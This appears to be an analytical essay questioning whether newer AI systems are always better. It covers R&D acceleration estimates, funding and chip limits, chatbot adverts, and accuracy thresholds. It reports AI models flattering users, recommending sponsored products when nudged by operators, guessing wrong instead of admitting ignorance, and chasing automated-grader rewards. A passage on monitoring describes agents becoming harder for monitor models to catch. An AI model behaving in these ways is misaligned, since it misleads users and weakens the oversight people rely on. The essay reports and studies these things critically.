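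A simplified version shows what that means. Suppose each gain in capability makes research faster and so leads to another gain r times as large. The total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. At r = 1 the gains never shrink, and the loop sustains itself. If the loop needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to get there, r is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI's help adds only 11–25% to the progress people would have made anyway. Naam argues that the loop is weak because ideas get harder to find and each advance takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be necessary just to keep up the present pace. He still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress", so his argument is no reason to dismiss AI's impact.

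The time each round takes also matters. If the first round took six months and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into a year. If no round could take less than a month, capability might still grow faster than exponentially, but it would be finite on every date. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the first kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

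Google DeepMind's own findings seemed to support Naam. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. Owen (2026) of Epoch AI concluded in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it could not yet do so, based on early evidence from a new test.

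On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement need not conflict with the October finding. He was using the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and such help could be large without speeding up overall progress if the remaining problems were getting harder. He was also promoting his company's models, whereas the October finding came from a safety report.

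METR got a different result at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. On well-specified tasks, METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate of acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of this.

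Five days later, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. They all now think 2027 will probably bring AI researchers that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

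In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. The forecasters concluded that the model was wrong, but could not establish why. At the bottom of METR's range, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2-fold.

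In the simple sum above, a 1.7-fold speed-up corresponds to an r of about 0.4, which is well above Naam's range but still too low for a self-sustaining loop. The comparison is rough, because r may be rising as models improve, and the AI Futures Project's forecast depends on further automation.

The day after METR's report came out, Cotra (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her essay and the AI Futures Project's update both rely on METR's findings, so they should not count as separate confirmations. A second company's data, with fewer redactions, would be more useful than another forecast based on the first company's data.

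### Money, chips, energy and a deliberate halt

Of the ways the trend could break, Carlini describes a loss of funding in the most detail. NASA's share of the US federal budget was 0.1% in 1958 and grew about fortyfold in seven years, but it halved within another five and never recovered. The cost of the largest AI training runs also rose quickly, from tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 to tens of millions five years later. If investors lost patience, companies would cancel their biggest training runs and data centres. They could still use the chips they already had, and researchers could keep looking for cheaper methods. Unlike the Moon landings, AI also has paying customers, whose payments could replace some of the lost investment.

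A shortage of chips would hold back some developers more than others. Obsolete cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's. Restricting chips can therefore delay one company or country without stopping frontier development elsewhere. A worldwide disruption to chip manufacturing would slow everyone, including researchers who need computing power to test ideas for using less of it.

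Energy limits how fast companies can open new data centres, but they can still get more out of existing ones. The cost of processing a million tokens (words or parts of words) fell from $37.50 with GPT-4 to $3.44 with GPT-5, partly because models and hardware became more efficient. A power shortage would therefore slow the growth of training more than the spread of abilities that models already have.

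A deliberate halt has become more plausible. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news reports, Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement, and OpenAI has joined its call for a slower pace but has made no specific commitments. One company's pause does not stop its rivals, but an enforced international agreement could stop the training of stronger models. People could still find new uses for existing ones.

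A halt would also make earlier forecasts hard to score. If governments stopped training because they believed dangerous AI was close, later models would fall below the trend even if it would otherwise have continued as forecast. The AI Futures Project deals with this by making its 2027 forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown.

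## How a newer system can be worse or no more useful

AI could overcome all of these obstacles and still leave some users worse off. Ethan Zuckerman, an internet scholar, offers web search as a precedent in Prospect's *Chatbots may not get better. Look at how search engines got worse* (2025). The servers and algorithms behind Google and Bing have improved over the past decade, but he and many others find the results worse, because marketers have learned to get their pages to the top. If a search engine starts to favour Reddit because people there seem to give honest opinions, marketers post links there.

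Zuckerman expects chatbots to attract the same kind of attention. Consultants who used to sell advice on search rankings now sell advice on influencing AI answers. He also thought, following Marcus, that progress might be levelling off. That now looks wrong, but his comparison with search doesn't depend on it.

### Adverts and planted reviews

*Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?* argues that chatbots may never again be as pleasant to shop with as they were when it was written. Rufus Rock, a co-author who has studied how Amazon ranks products, once asked ChatGPT for a candle that smelled somewhere between a pine forest and an old bookshop. It gave him five good suggestions, and he bought one. But OpenAI was reportedly losing money even on its most expensive subscriptions, and would have to make up the losses somehow.

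In earlier research on Amazon, for example, Rock and his colleagues found that the adverts people clicked on most were often 17% more expensive and a third less relevant than the unpaid results. Adverts made up a quarter of the products on the first page, and half of those adverts repeated a product already on the page as an unpaid result.

OpenAI has since introduced adverts in ChatGPT, starting in February 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. By then the adverts were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports that the search-marketing firm SE Ranking tried 50,000 prompts and found adverts on 25–30% of commercial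 queries. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of adverts that let users talk to a business's own AI agent.

It is less clear whether the answers have got worse. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the companies' promises. OpenAI says it labels adverts, puts them below the answer, doesn't let them influence it and keeps them off its paid tiers. Anthropic says Claude will have no adverts. Rock's figures don't necessarily apply to ChatGPT, because Amazon's adverts take up places in the list of results, while OpenAI says it puts adverts below the answer.

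However, models will often favour a sponsor if their operator nudges them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 frontier models, when nudged, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price. The paper's own tests on twelve models showed that a user can defeat such recommendations with a short prompt. Neither result is evidence that OpenAI nudges ChatGPT in this way. Someone could check by asking the same model the same shopping questions from free and paid accounts every few months, and comparing the prices and relevance of the recommendations.

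Adverts can also improve what free users get. Willison quotes the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who wrote in 2026 that OpenAI wants advertising partly to cover the cost of the 90% or more of users who don't pay, and partly to give them its most powerful models. OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its advertising revenue had reached a yearly rate of $1 billion by the end of August. Free users could therefore get better answers with more adverts around them.

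Whether a newer system is worse also depends on who is judging. In *Questioning the inevitability of better tech*, a Jisc essay for teachers, Chris Thomson points out that a platform may seem worse to its users but work as well as ever for its owner, who is making more money from them.

McKenzie's reply about bloated websites answers anyone who concludes from web search that the models themselves will decline, but it doesn't answer Rock, who accepts that the technology may keep improving while the product gets worse.

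Storing an old model's weights doesn't protect it from planted reviews, because the model still has to search today's web. ChatGPT found a good candle for Rock because buyers had discussed it honestly online, and he warns that marketers are now filling forums with AI-written chatter. If half the reviews are fake, the same model will recommend worse candles. The claim that AI will never be worse than it is now can therefore fail for tasks that depend on other people's behaviour, especially when those people gain by making the task harder. Newer models may be better at spotting fakes, but marketers will also have newer models to write them.

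### New models that lose something

Sometimes the model itself changes for the worse. Developers ask people to compare answers, then train the model to give the kind those people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy. Zuckerman has received dozens of emails announcing scientific breakthroughs, none of them comprehensible, and suspects that chatbots encouraged the senders' delusions.

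In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and users found that it praised even their bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. It later explained that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened the signals that limited flattery. The update had done well in the company's tests before release, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off.

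OpenAI could undo the damage because it still had the earlier version, so the episode is consistent with the floor claim. But ChatGPT's users had to wait for the company to act. Users also disagreed about what counted as an improvement. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, many asked for the old model back because they missed its personality.

An owner may also change a model on purpose. Zuckerman's example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. When a user asked about the biggest threat to western civilisation, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk disliked the answer, and the next day Grok named low fertility rates, which is Musk's view. Making a model more capable would not prevent this, because a more capable model may just be better at arguing for whatever its owner believes.

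The clearest recent case of a mixed upgrade is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it 5 points above GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general index, at a 20% lower price, but finds no improvement on the firm's coding agent index. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points below its predecessor on the coding index, mainly because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers.

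Mowshowitz's review, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), describes OpenAI's latest model as having very high intelligence but "very low wisdom". He found that it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted, and that it was good at pursuing whatever an automated grader would reward. Most of the reactions he gathered were negative, and Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". A week later, in *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that the model "took steps back on many forms of usefulness" and that he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. He preferred this earlier model from a rival despite having spent years telling people that AI will keep improving.

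His review is one experienced user's judgement, and at least one test result conflicts with it. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the model improved most in alignment, meaning how well an AI acts as people intend. It scored 37.6%, four times the previous best, largely because it asked permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz thinks such measures have considerable shortcomings. But a hospital may care more about leaked records than about how pleasant the model is to work with, and could find the new version a clear improvement.

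Artificial Analysis also measured how often the model guesses. When GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. It came second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for factual knowledge, but in October the firm had measured much lower guessing rates for two Google models, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that knows more therefore doesn't necessarily guess less. The firm gives no figure for GPT-6 Astra, so these results don't show that guessing got worse from that version to GPT-6.2 Astra.

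If a model answers a share a of all questions correctly and guesses on a share h of the others, the chance that any answer it gives is right is

P(right, given an answer) = a / (a + h(1 − a))

Suppose one model knows half the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest. If its guesses are all wrong, about 63% of the answers it gives are right. Under the same assumption, a model that knows only 40% of the answers but guesses on just 4% of the rest is right in about 94% of the answers it gives. Someone who can't check the answers would be better off with the second model, even though it knows less.

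### Better, but not good enough

*Are better models better?*, which Evans published in January 2025, centres on the problem of checking a model's answers. He asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census gives 21,982. ChatGPT's answer was wrong, and it was still wrong after he supplied the census document and explained where to look. He could find the error only by looking up the figure himself, which was the work he had wanted to avoid. A better model might be more likely to be right, but that was not enough because he needed the correct number.

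Nearly two years later, current models may well pass this test. The argument still applies to any answer the user can't check, although it depends on the user needing a high level of accuracy. Evans allows that models might become right 99.99% of the time, and that it then wouldn't matter whether they understood anything. If a right answer has benefit V and a wrong one does harm W, using an unchecked answer is worthwhile only when the probability that it is right is above W/(V + W). If the harm is 99 times the benefit, that threshold is 99%. A model that improved from 60% to 90% would score much higher on a benchmark, but it would still be below the threshold and so no more useful to this user.

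Small gains in accuracy can matter much more when accuracy is already high. If a report contains 50 figures and errors are independent, a model that gets each figure right 99% of the time will produce an error-free report about 61% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to 95%.

Checking also often takes less work than Evans suggests. If a model gives the page number, a reader can confirm a census figure in a minute. Evans notes that AI had caught on early in software and marketing, where people can usually see or test for mistakes. A product that makes its answers easier to check may therefore become useful before the underlying model is accurate enough to trust.

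The bloggers Atrios and Kevin Drum had argued over the same issue in early 2024, after OpenAI showed a system that generated video. Drum's post, *AI video isn’t perfect yet. So what?*, quotes Atrios as doubting that editing out a sixth finger was worth anyone's time. Atrios granted that these systems would improve, but added that "some things need to be better than pretty good to be useful". Drum replied that ChatGPT was only 15 months old, and that even at half their recent pace of improvement, language models would "take over the world" by about 2030. If they reached a limit, he expected another method to replace them.

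Drum has been right so far about the pace, but he was answering a point that Atrios had already conceded. Neither said how good AI video had to be, or for what purpose. Someone making a joke video for friends can tolerate an extra finger, but a film studio may need to control every frame. One of Drum's readers remarked that small improvements can make you much better at climbing a tree without getting you any closer to the moon. The warning is fair, but it assumes a very distant goal, and for many uses of video the goal was much closer.

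People may also fail to benefit from a model's existing abilities. In the 2026 passage that Willison quotes, Evans wrote that AI hasn't changed the life of someone who uses it a couple of times a week at most and can't think what to do with it on an average day. Heavy users have complaints too. In *Astra for Coding* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher called GPT-6 Astra "an incredibly impressive model" but compared AI engineering to *neijuan*, a Chinese term for competition that demands ever more effort without improving the output. These are impressions, so a firm that wants to know whether a new model helps should measure finished work rather than rely on how its programmers feel.

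### Safety and access

A newer system can also be more capable but worse in other ways, such as being harder to monitor. Companies that let AI agents work alone often use a second model to monitor them. It reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and can block an action before it causes harm. In its tests of new frontier models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) had already warned that capability was advancing faster than several of the practices people use to manage risk.

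This makes the heuristic a more persuasive warning, because dangerous systems may become harder to catch as AI becomes less clumsy. That isn't inevitable, since developers could put more effort into keeping their models easy to monitor, but making models more capable won't be enough to achieve this.

The same finding makes the saying less reassuring for a buyer. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and the monitor stops 9 of those actions. If the next model takes a harmful action in only 5 of every 1,000 tasks but the monitor stops only 3, the seller could truthfully advertise that harmful actions have halved, even though the number that get through has doubled from 1 to 2.

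Buyers may never get the best models. *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* (Marcus, August 2026) described GPT-6 Astra as amazing while OpenAI was still testing it internally and the public was waiting for its release. Developers might permanently keep a future model to themselves if they decide it is too dangerous to sell or more valuable for their own research. The best AI would then keep improving while customers saw little change, and anyone who judged the risk by the products on sale would underestimate it.

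### Checking a promised improvement

When someone says that the next version will fix a problem, it helps to ask which property will improve, for whom, and at what level it will be good enough. A law firm whose research tool invents citations might answer like this:

- **Which property?** The share of citations that really exist and support the point.
- **For whom?** The firm's own lawyers, using the version it pays for. A result from an unreleased model or an expensive setting may not apply to them.
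- **At what level?** That depends on who checks. If nobody does, a brief with 40 citations needs each one to be right 99.9% of the time to have a 96% chance of containing no errors. If a junior lawyer looks up every citation anyway, 95% leaves about two to replace, and the tool may already save time.
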